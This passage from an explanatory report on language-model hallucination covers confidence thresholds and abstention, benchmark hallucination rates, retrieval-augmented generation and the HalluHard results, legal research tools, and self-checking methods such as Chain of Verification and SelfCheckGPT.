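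Moon's own experiments show how easily one can mistake more abstention for compliance. The experiments used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," abstention rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased abstention.

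Abstention may have had little room to rise from such a high level, but without the extra line, the higher threshold reduced it by 5.5 points. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points. Some decisions were also inconsistent from one threshold to the next. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9 unless its confidence has changed, but one of the 12 versions made this kind of reversal on 40% of questions.

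The models might have failed because they misjudged their own chances. To test this, Moon showed them their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Their decisions still hardly depended on the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about 3 points.

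Training on thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. On the factual questions Moon tested, the training did not reduce accuracy when the model had to answer, or make it abstain more when the prompt stated no threshold. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at a threshold not used in training, so the failure may be specific to OLMo.

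Terven and colleagues suggest one reason why reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to follow a stated threshold. Their training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others' average. Under their rescaled form of the rule, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and abstaining 0, where t is the threshold. If every sampled response is an answer, raising t lowers all the scores equally. The differences between them don't change, so training on that question doesn't teach the model anything about the threshold. In their tests, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by about 2 points. Coverage fell about as much in a control model whose training reward ignored the threshold.

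Larger commercial models respond more than Moon's, as the results for GPT-5 and its rivals show. But GPT-4o leaned towards caution in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions there even when the stated threshold was only 10%. Developers who need a particular threshold can train a separate model for it. Moon cites *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025), which found that models each trained for a single penalty beat an external filter when the penalty was high.

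An external filter at least guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers, but not that the answers will be better. When Moon calibrated a filter on general trivia and applied it to questions that included obscure subjects, the filter did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining.

### How often current models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields, does not penalize models for declining to answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the confidence threshold for answering is again 0.5. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46, although it had the highest accuracy, 68%.

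The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Carbon's rate is 11%, but it gets about 4.6% of all questions wrong. If w is the percentage it gets wrong, it gets 54 + w right, so w is 11% of the remaining 46 − w. Fable 5.1 gets 68 − 46 = 22% of questions wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention | Hallucination rate |
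|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 4.6% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it is wrong nearly five times as often. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If neither changed its answers, Fable 5.1 would score higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of three times the credit, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

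A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so its score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46. Given its 4% rate, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model could get a rate of zero by answering nothing, and a model that got 95% of the questions right would have a rate of 100% if it guessed wrongly on the rest.

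### The cost of abstaining too often

A common objection is that people won't use a system that keeps declining to answer. The commenter who expected a more cautious Bing to be "super-boring" made the same complaint. If one company's assistant declines to answer when uncertain and a competitor's always answers, users may prefer the competitor's, at least until they notice its errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar pressure on developers, who are slow to adopt methods that reduce hallucination because those methods often lower accuracy scores.

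Models sometimes abstain so often that users lose many useful answers. At a threshold of 0.75, the OLMo model that Moon trained on two thresholds declined about 94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and with enough confidence to pass. In the experiment with the added line about abstaining, models answered 7% of questions at a threshold of 0.5. A filter calibrated on the same questions let through answers to 46% of them, and 71% of those answers were right.

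But the losses can be small compared with the errors avoided. GPT-5's safeguard withheld about seven right answers per hundred questions and removed about 30 wrong ones. Carbon failed to give a full answer to more than a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience, but ordinary users would see this less often because version 1.1 of the test leaves out questions that most models now get right. Better selection also reduces the loss of right answers. Terven's selector gave more of them than the confidence filter did, without giving more wrong ones.

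These experiments score only answers, so they don't show whether people would really leave. The reply to the objection is strongest where errors have serious consequences, as with the elevator, and weakest for casual questions, where many people may prefer a guess that the system labels as one. Users rarely state a threshold, so developers have to choose one for them. Developers can also have the system look for evidence before it declines to answer.

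## How far does retrieval reduce false claims?

Looking for evidence works very well on questions with short, well-documented answers. GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly in tests by Kalai and colleagues. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering and can search the web, though other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed to the gain. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are probably faulty, so there is little left to improve.

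Long answers are harder to get right. When Fan and colleagues asked models for detailed answers on specialized subjects, the best system with web search still failed about 30% of the researchers' checks.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the scientist from the earlier example asks where protein P sits in the cell. A typical system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes five steps:

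1. The system turns the question into a search query, such as "protein P location in cell".
2. A search program looks for matching passages. It may match keywords, compare embeddings, or do both.
3. A second program compares the candidates with the query more carefully and keeps the best few.
4. The system pastes these passages into the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

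In the last step, the model samples tokens as it does for any other text. If the input contains the sentence "P is found in the mitochondria", "mitochondria" becomes a much more likely continuation. But retrieval doesn't check the answer against the passages, so the answer can still depart from them, and a citation can point to a passage that doesn't support the sentence before it.

### Where the steps fail

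Search can miss the right passage or return it in a misleading form. Most systems divide long documents into short passages, which can separate a pronoun from the name it stands for. For example, a passage might begin "It moves to the nucleus under heat" when "it" refers to protein Q, which is named only in the previous passage. Longer passages keep more context but include more irrelevant material.

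*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of tests on models that search the web, attributes 38.8% of errors to failed retrieval. Another 32.7% came from sources on the right topic whose details didn't answer the question. The second kind is hard to avoid because search programs rank passages mainly by relevance. A page that puts P in the nucleus and one that puts it in the mitochondria are about equally relevant to a question about P's location, whichever is true.

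The same tests included questions with false premises. GPT-5 answered 19% of these correctly, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing among six options, while Grok 4 answered 70% correctly. A search about a false premise may still return many pages on its subject, and the model has to detect that none of them supports the premise.

Sources can also contradict each other. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, models that don't reason before answering, such as GPT-4.1, scored close to zero. The researchers chose these questions for their difficulty, so the scores show that bad search results can make a model fail, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

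When a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the passage may be more recent, or it may be false. Models often accept a supplied answer that they could recognize as wrong, and they are more easily misled when that answer matches a mistake they would have made anyway. Retrieval may therefore give little protection against misconceptions that are common both in training text and on the web.

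Even an accurate source can lead to a false answer. One AI system answered that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama. It had retrieved the title of a chapter in a scholarly book on religion and politics, "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", and restated the question as fact.

Some researchers isolate this last step by giving models the documents directly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models this way since 2023. Because existing hallucination detectors had limitations, the company added a judging model that uses examples of hallucinations marked by people. These tests measure whether a model's output is supported by the documents it was given, so a model can pass while repeating a false claim from one of them.

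### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer them. When the passages were sufficient, models answered more questions correctly, but when a model didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. When the passages were insufficient, models abstained more often and gave more wrong answers. Gemma 27B, the smallest model in the study, had particular trouble avoiding these wrong answers.

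A passage that is related to the question but doesn't answer it could plausibly lead a model to guess, because it supplies the kind of names and numbers the question asks for. But the model might have guessed without any passages, so testing this requires asking the same questions with and without them and comparing how often the model abstains.

*Sufficient Context* found that models answered a large share of questions correctly even when the retrieved passages were insufficient, perhaps by combining partial clues with knowledge from training. A model that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would withhold those correct answers along with the wrong ones.

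### What HalluHard measures

Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Except in programming, Fan and colleagues prompted the models to support their factual claims with citations. The research questions came from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of which had been cited only 5 to 30 times.

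Software then extracted claims with citations from the answers and skipped hedged statements. For each claim, a judging system using GPT-5-mini searched the web, read web pages and PDFs, and checked whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For each model and field, the team judged up to 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. In programming, where answers rarely cite sources, they judged whole responses and failed any that used a package, function or argument that doesn't exist.

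The table gives failure rates for the two models that the team tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
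| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average failure rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. With search, Opus did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse in law. These changes of two or three percentage points could be chance, but they give no sign that search helped in either case. In law, reasoning made more difference to GPT-5.2 than search did. Without search, its failure rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, although it didn't fall steadily.

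These figures don't measure how often claims are false, because a true claim can fail the test. Under the instructions for judging legal claims, for example, a claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or if the source supports its description only in part. The test without search is also unusually hard because a model has to cite specialized sources from memory, so part of the benefit of search is that it makes the required citations possible.

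To check the judging system, two postgraduate students read the sources for more than 120 claims in ten research answers. The system's verdicts matched their joint verdicts 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed as cited and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. On the question of support, the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors in judging could shift the rates by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

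### Real papers that don't support the claim

On research questions, search cut Opus's reference failures, meaning sources that don't exist or don't match the citation, from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%. Claims that their sources didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that unsupported claims fell much less than reference failures. The difference is modest for Opus, whose unsupported claims fell by 65% and reference failures by 82%, but much larger for GPT-5.2, at 30% and 77%.

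The two kinds of error overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures leaves the claims whose sources exist but don't support them. The shares below are calculated from the published rates for research questions.

| Model | Source missing or miscited | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
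| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.2's claims that passed, but it hardly changed the share that cited a real source that didn't support them. A search result gives the model an accurate title and link to copy, but to describe a paper's findings accurately, the model has to read the relevant part and keep to it. One failed claim in the study, that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", cited the real SimpleQA paper, which says that the reference answers should not change over time.

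Search also makes the remaining errors harder for readers to notice. Someone who only checks that each cited source exists would catch 46% of Opus's failed claims without search but only 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the figure drops from 37% to 12%. Search reduces the total number of errors, but a working link is weak evidence that the claim citing it is correct.

Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, though the judging system could. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT retrieved research papers more often, and they think this probably explains the difference between the two. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read. Those sources would suit a reader who wants background, but a scientist who needs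 the details of an experiment has to read the original paper.

### Longer conversations and newer models

A model's earlier answers are part of its input on later turns, so an invented reference can have the same effect as a bad retrieved document. Failure rates in law, research and medicine rose as conversations went on. In research conversations without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. Failure rates fell in programming, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up requests that narrowed from building something to fixing a particular function.

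They also asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks, papers and places and others about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain when the subject was invented and to guess when it was obscure. The team suspects that the training text contains enough about obscure subjects to prompt an answer but too little to make it correct. A system that searches only when the model seems not to recognize a subject might therefore skip searches on obscure subjects, where they would help most.

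The newest models in HalluHard date from December 2025, and their developers have since released successors, so its failure rates aren't estimates for current systems. Newer models did better within the study. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5 failed 71.8% of the checks on average, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, failed 58.8%. Whether search still leaves as many unsupported claims in current models' answers depends on how well those models can open and read full documents.

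Models also score higher with search on other benchmarks from the same period, but these scores measure accuracy rather than how often models make false claims. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports separate scores for questions answered from memory and questions answered with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the differences between scores don't measure the effect of search. A model can also score low from memory because it often abstains, in which case search may have added right answers without removing many false ones.

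### Legal research tools

Companies were marketing retrieval as a cure for hallucination well before these tests. In 2023, the legal research company Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) describe the first preregistered test of such products, in which the researchers recorded their plan before collecting results.

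In tests, Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Taken literally, LexisNexis's promise was only that the cases its tool cited would be real, so the company could keep it even if the tool misstated what those cases decided.

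HalluHard comes close to a retest, since 200 of its 250 legal questions come from Magesh and Surani. Even with web search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of legal claims, so a lawyer would still have to check many citations. These rates don't show whether the technology has improved since 2024, because HalluHard scores individual claims under its own strict rules and tested general-purpose models instead of the legal products.

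### Searching again after the draft

A system can also draft an answer first and then use retrieval to check each claim. The judging system in HalluHard checks claims this way, searching up to five times per claim and stopping once it has enough evidence. An older method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, reads only the short extracts shown in search results. The older method agreed with the two students on 81.8% of verdicts about support, compared with 87.9% for the newer system, a difference of roughly seven verdicts on about 120 claims.

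A check with this accuracy could still remove many errors. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and the validator misclassifies 12% of the supported claims and 12% of the unsupported ones. It would let through about 62 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, and remove about 8 supported claims by mistake. The unsupported share of the answer would fall from 30% to about 6%.

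That estimate assumes that the validator's mistakes are spread evenly, but they probably cluster on subtle claims that the generator also gets wrong. If both rely on the same false page, the validator will confirm the generator's error. The check uses documents from outside the generator, but a language model still has to interpret them.

### What retrieval does to originality

Retrieved documents could make a model's ideas either more or less original. A paper on how yeast cells survive heat might describe a mechanism that the model would not otherwise have connected with protein P, and so suggest how P could protect Q. But a retrieved passage also makes the model more likely to repeat its wording and ideas. If many systems retrieve the same few popular pages, their answers may become more alike even as each becomes more accurate.

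Researchers have measured very little of this directly. The small gains and losses in the experiment by Mohor and colleagues came from documents that often had little to do with the problems. *Pigeonholing* suggests that text in the input can narrow what a model generates, but the text it tested was wrong answers, not retrieved documents. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that models frequently cited English-language sources, such as the English Wikipedia, even for questions in other languages, especially Hindi. This suggests a narrow pool of sources, but the tests didn't measure the variety of ideas.

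In a direct experiment, researchers would give a model the same open-ended requests with no documents, with documents on the same topic, and with documents from distant fields. They would then count the distinct ideas in each condition and have experts judge which are good. They would also need to check whether an idea that looks new repeats one of the retrieved documents.

A rule that deletes every claim without a supporting source would also delete every new hypothesis, since no document states it yet. A system can still use retrieval to check a hypothesis's premises and look for earlier versions of the idea. If the search finds none, the idea may be new, or the relevant paper may use different terms, such as another name for the same protein.

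## Can a model find its own errors?

A language model that gives a wrong date in a biography may still give the right one when asked directly. Researchers at Meta and ETH Zürich saw this pattern when they asked Llama 65B, one of Meta's early open models, for lists such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the people it named were correct answers, but when they asked it about each person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

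*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-checking method based on this difference. The method uses no documents, only further prompts to the same model.

### A biography with a false date

Chain of Verification has four steps. In this invented example, a model writes about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and gets one date wrong.

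1. **Draft.** The model writes: "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. She published her notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1848 and died in 1852."
2. **Write questions.** The model turns the draft's claims into questions: "When was Ada Lovelace born?", "When did Ada Lovelace publish her notes on the Analytical Engine?" and "When did Ada Lovelace die?"
3. **Answer them.** In separate prompts that leave out the draft, the model answers 1815, 1843 and 1852.
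4. **Revise.** The model compares these answers with the draft, finds that 1848 conflicts with 1843, and corrects the date.

If the draft were still in the input at step 3, the model would be likely to answer "1848" because the text it is continuing already contains that answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by generating biographies in several ways. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt without the draft. A third version added a prompt for each question that compared the answer with the draft. Software checked the resulting facts against retrieved documents. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

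| Version | Facts per biography | Share correct | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the wrong facts and few of the correct ones. Hiding the draft also helped, but less than the explicit comparison. The method removed a larger share of correct answers on lists of people by profession and birthplace, where correct answers fell from 0.59 to 0.38 per question and wrong ones fell from 2.95 to 0.68.

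The wording of the questions also matters. A yes/no question such as "Did Ada Lovelace publish her notes in 1848?" repeats the false date in the prompt, and Dhuliawala's team noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether the fact was right or wrong. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final answers were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

A question also has to test the same claim that the draft makes. The paper's example of an inconsistency doesn't meet this requirement. The draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, the model's question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are correct because they refer to different events, so a system that flagged them as inconsistent would treat a true statement as an error.

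If the model had never learned when Lovelace published her notes, its answer at step 3 would be another guess, such as 1845. The mismatch between the two dates might reveal the problem, but the revision could replace one false date with another, so deleting the date would be safer. The method mostly increased variety in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, so it appears to do little harm to creative work.

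### Comparing a passage with fresh samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a passage against other passages the model writes from the same prompt. Like semantic entropy, the method relies on invented details changing from sample to sample, but it doesn't require turning each claim into a question.

For the paper "SelfCheckGPT", researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. For every sentence in the original passage, they asked a language model whether each new version supported it. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it. If 16 of the 20 versions fail to support "She published her notes in 1848", that sentence scores 0.8.

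Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong. The table shows how well different scores ranked the sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gets 100, and a random one gets the percentage of sentences in the target group.

| Score | Finding wrong sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 27.0 |
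| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| Same test with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 73.1 |

A single paragraph from Wikipedia was at least as useful as 20 samples. It also raised the correlation between whole-passage scores and human ratings from 0.78 to 0.86. The advantage disappeared with some simpler ways of comparing texts, such as counting words, because one paragraph has too few words for useful counts.

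These figures are weak evidence about newer models, because GPT-3 was wrong so often and newer models' remaining errors may be more consistent. Like semantic entropy, the method misses errors that every sample repeats, and it can flag a new hypothesis as an invented fact if only one sample contains it.

### Critique and revise

A model can also read its own draft, list the faults and write a new version. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the standard form of this loop to Self-Refine (2023). The prompt for the critique needs careful wording, because asking a model to find errors suggests that there are some. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) asks for a skeptical reading but tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. It also tells the model to flag only specific mistakes in facts or logic, and not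 to write a new answer yet.

Early results for reasoning tasks were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their answers and then answer again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
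| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The commonsense test is multiple choice, and its wrong options often look relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues think asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it towards a different option even when its first choice was right. They tried other wordings of the request with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy still fell.

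Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of self-correction loop. Some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on school maths rose to 84.3%. In another case, the first prompt was unclear. The task was to write a text containing certain words, and a better first prompt raised the score from 53.0 to 81.8. Self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

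In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no major study in which prompting alone led a model to correct itself on general tasks under fair conditions. The exception was tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as Chain of Verification's lists, where the model can check one name at a time. Self-correction also worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been trained on many examples of feedback, often more than 100,000.

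According to Kamoi and colleagues, models can usually fix an error once they have reliable feedback about it, but they struggle to produce that feedback themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) cites supporting work by Tyen and colleagues, in which telling a model where its reasoning went wrong improved its corrections.

### Reflection in reasoning models

Those studies mostly predate reasoning models, which often recheck their working without being asked. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues measured how much this rechecking helps. They collected 3,427 solutions to five sets of maths problems from each of eight models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Software found each candidate answer in the models' working and compared it with the correct one.

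More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer left it unchanged. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure partly reflects the models' skill, since a model should confirm an answer that is correct. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time and reflection raises that to 73%, reflection has fixed a net tenth of its errors. Even this may understate the value of checking, because it excludes errors the model corrects before its first complete answer.

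Reflection seems to be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after one to six possible answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on solutions with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions show several routes to the same result.

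Stronger models may be worse at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. One explanation is that weak models make many careless slips, which rechecking can catch, while strong models' remaining errors come from deeper misunderstandings.

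### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A proof may likewise take years to find, but a reader can check it one step at a time. In both cases, the proposed answer contains what the checker needs to judge it.

A model has no such help with birthdays and other isolated facts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model's feedback on its own output can't supply missing knowledge.

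A model may recognize a fact before it can recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on ten wordings each of 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. As training went on, they asked the models to supply each answer and to judge correct and incorrect candidate answers. Every model learned to judge the answers before it could supply them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to supply the old answers but could still recognize many of them.

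Recognition is easier than recall partly because the model only has to choose between true and false, rather than generate the whole answer from its vocabulary. The difficulty of recognition also depends on which wrong answers the model has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London". Errors in a model's own draft are the harder kind, because the model wrote them as likely answers.

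With too little training data, models could neither supply nor recognize a fact. The team found the same pattern when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could often both supply and recognize recent, widely reported figures. For less widely reported ones, they could recognize the right figure but not supply it, and for the most obscure ones they could do neither. They could never reliably do both for lottery numbers. So a self-check can help most with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognize but not often enough to recall.

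Facts that change cause another problem. When Davidson's team replaced an answer in the training text, the models began giving the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. A yes/no check would therefore pass an outdated claim. An open question, as in Chain of Verification, should reveal the conflict because the model would give the new answer.

### A second model as judge

Many systems use a different model to judge the draft. Different models often make the same errors, so this check is weaker than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

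*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models did so 97% of the time on one benchmark, as one might expect from related models. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so replacing a judge model with a more accurate one may not make the check more independent.

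*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes the vote's weak result to shared errors, noting that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors than the vote's result or the 98.4% figure. If every question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, and a vote can lose to the best model simply because most of the voters are weaker.

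Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 65 questions, and about 98% of those answers will be right. If instead the second model is also wrong on 12 of the 20 questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option 87% of the time on those 12, they will agree on about 82 questions, but only 87% of those answers will be right.

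Two models can agree on an answer with high confidence and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four were wrong on six of the questions, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is too small to show that the models share errors more often than chance would predict, and some of the questions may be faulty.

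A judge might also favour text that it wrote itself. SelfCheckGPT offers a limited comparison. With four samples per passage, GPT-3's scores for its own passages had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, and ChatGPT's scores for the same passages had a correlation of 0.76. The gap is small, and ChatGPT may have been the better judge. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, so self-preference isn't universal. But a preference for good writing doesn't help much with finding factual errors, since a well-written paragraph can contain a false date.

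### The same computing budget

A self-check uses computing power that could go towards more attempts at the original task. The simplest alternative is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two approaches using the formula

cost = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. If checks and solutions are equally long, ten solutions with four checks each cost 50 units, the same as 50 solutions without checks.

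Majority voting did better than self-checking when computing was limited. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B checked its own solutions to problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition, it needed four times as much computing to match voting. With 16 times as much, checking did 2.5% better, which is less than one extra problem because the competition has only 30.

Checking can help more when correct answers are rare. If three of 50 solutions are right and 20 share the same wrong answer, voting will choose the wrong answer, but a good checker can still pick out one of the three. On AIME 2024, checking nearly doubled the success rate of a small Llama model but used 256 times as much computation. The checker had trained on examples written by GPT-4o, so it did not rely only on what the small model had learned.

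A newer comparison, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), allowed both methods to decline problems. A verifier that examined solutions step by step was right on 92 of the 105 answers it accepted over three runs, or 87.6%. Voting among eight attempts by Qwen3-14B was right on 29 of 35, or 82.9%, and two more right answers would have put it ahead. The verifier writes as many tokens as the eight attempts, but it also reads a great deal of text. If that text is counted too, voting could use 19 attempts on the same budget.

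In tests by Huang and colleagues, debate between models was less accurate on school maths than a simple vote. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each problem for two rounds, producing nine responses, and scored 83.0%. A vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

Self-checking has its clearest use in long texts such as biographies. No two generated biographies are identical, so a system can't just take the most common one. It has to compare individual claims, as SelfCheckGPT does, or ask separate questions about them, as Chain of Verification does. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared Chain of Verification with a single draft, but the best version of the method needs about 27 prompts for a biography with 12 facts: one for the draft, one to write the questions, 12 for the answers, 12 for the comparisons and one for the revision. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computing. A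 fair test would use the same amount of computing to sample several biographies and keep only the claims that recur.

Neither approach can replace an outside source for facts that the model never learned.

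## What happens when an outside test decides which outputs to keep?

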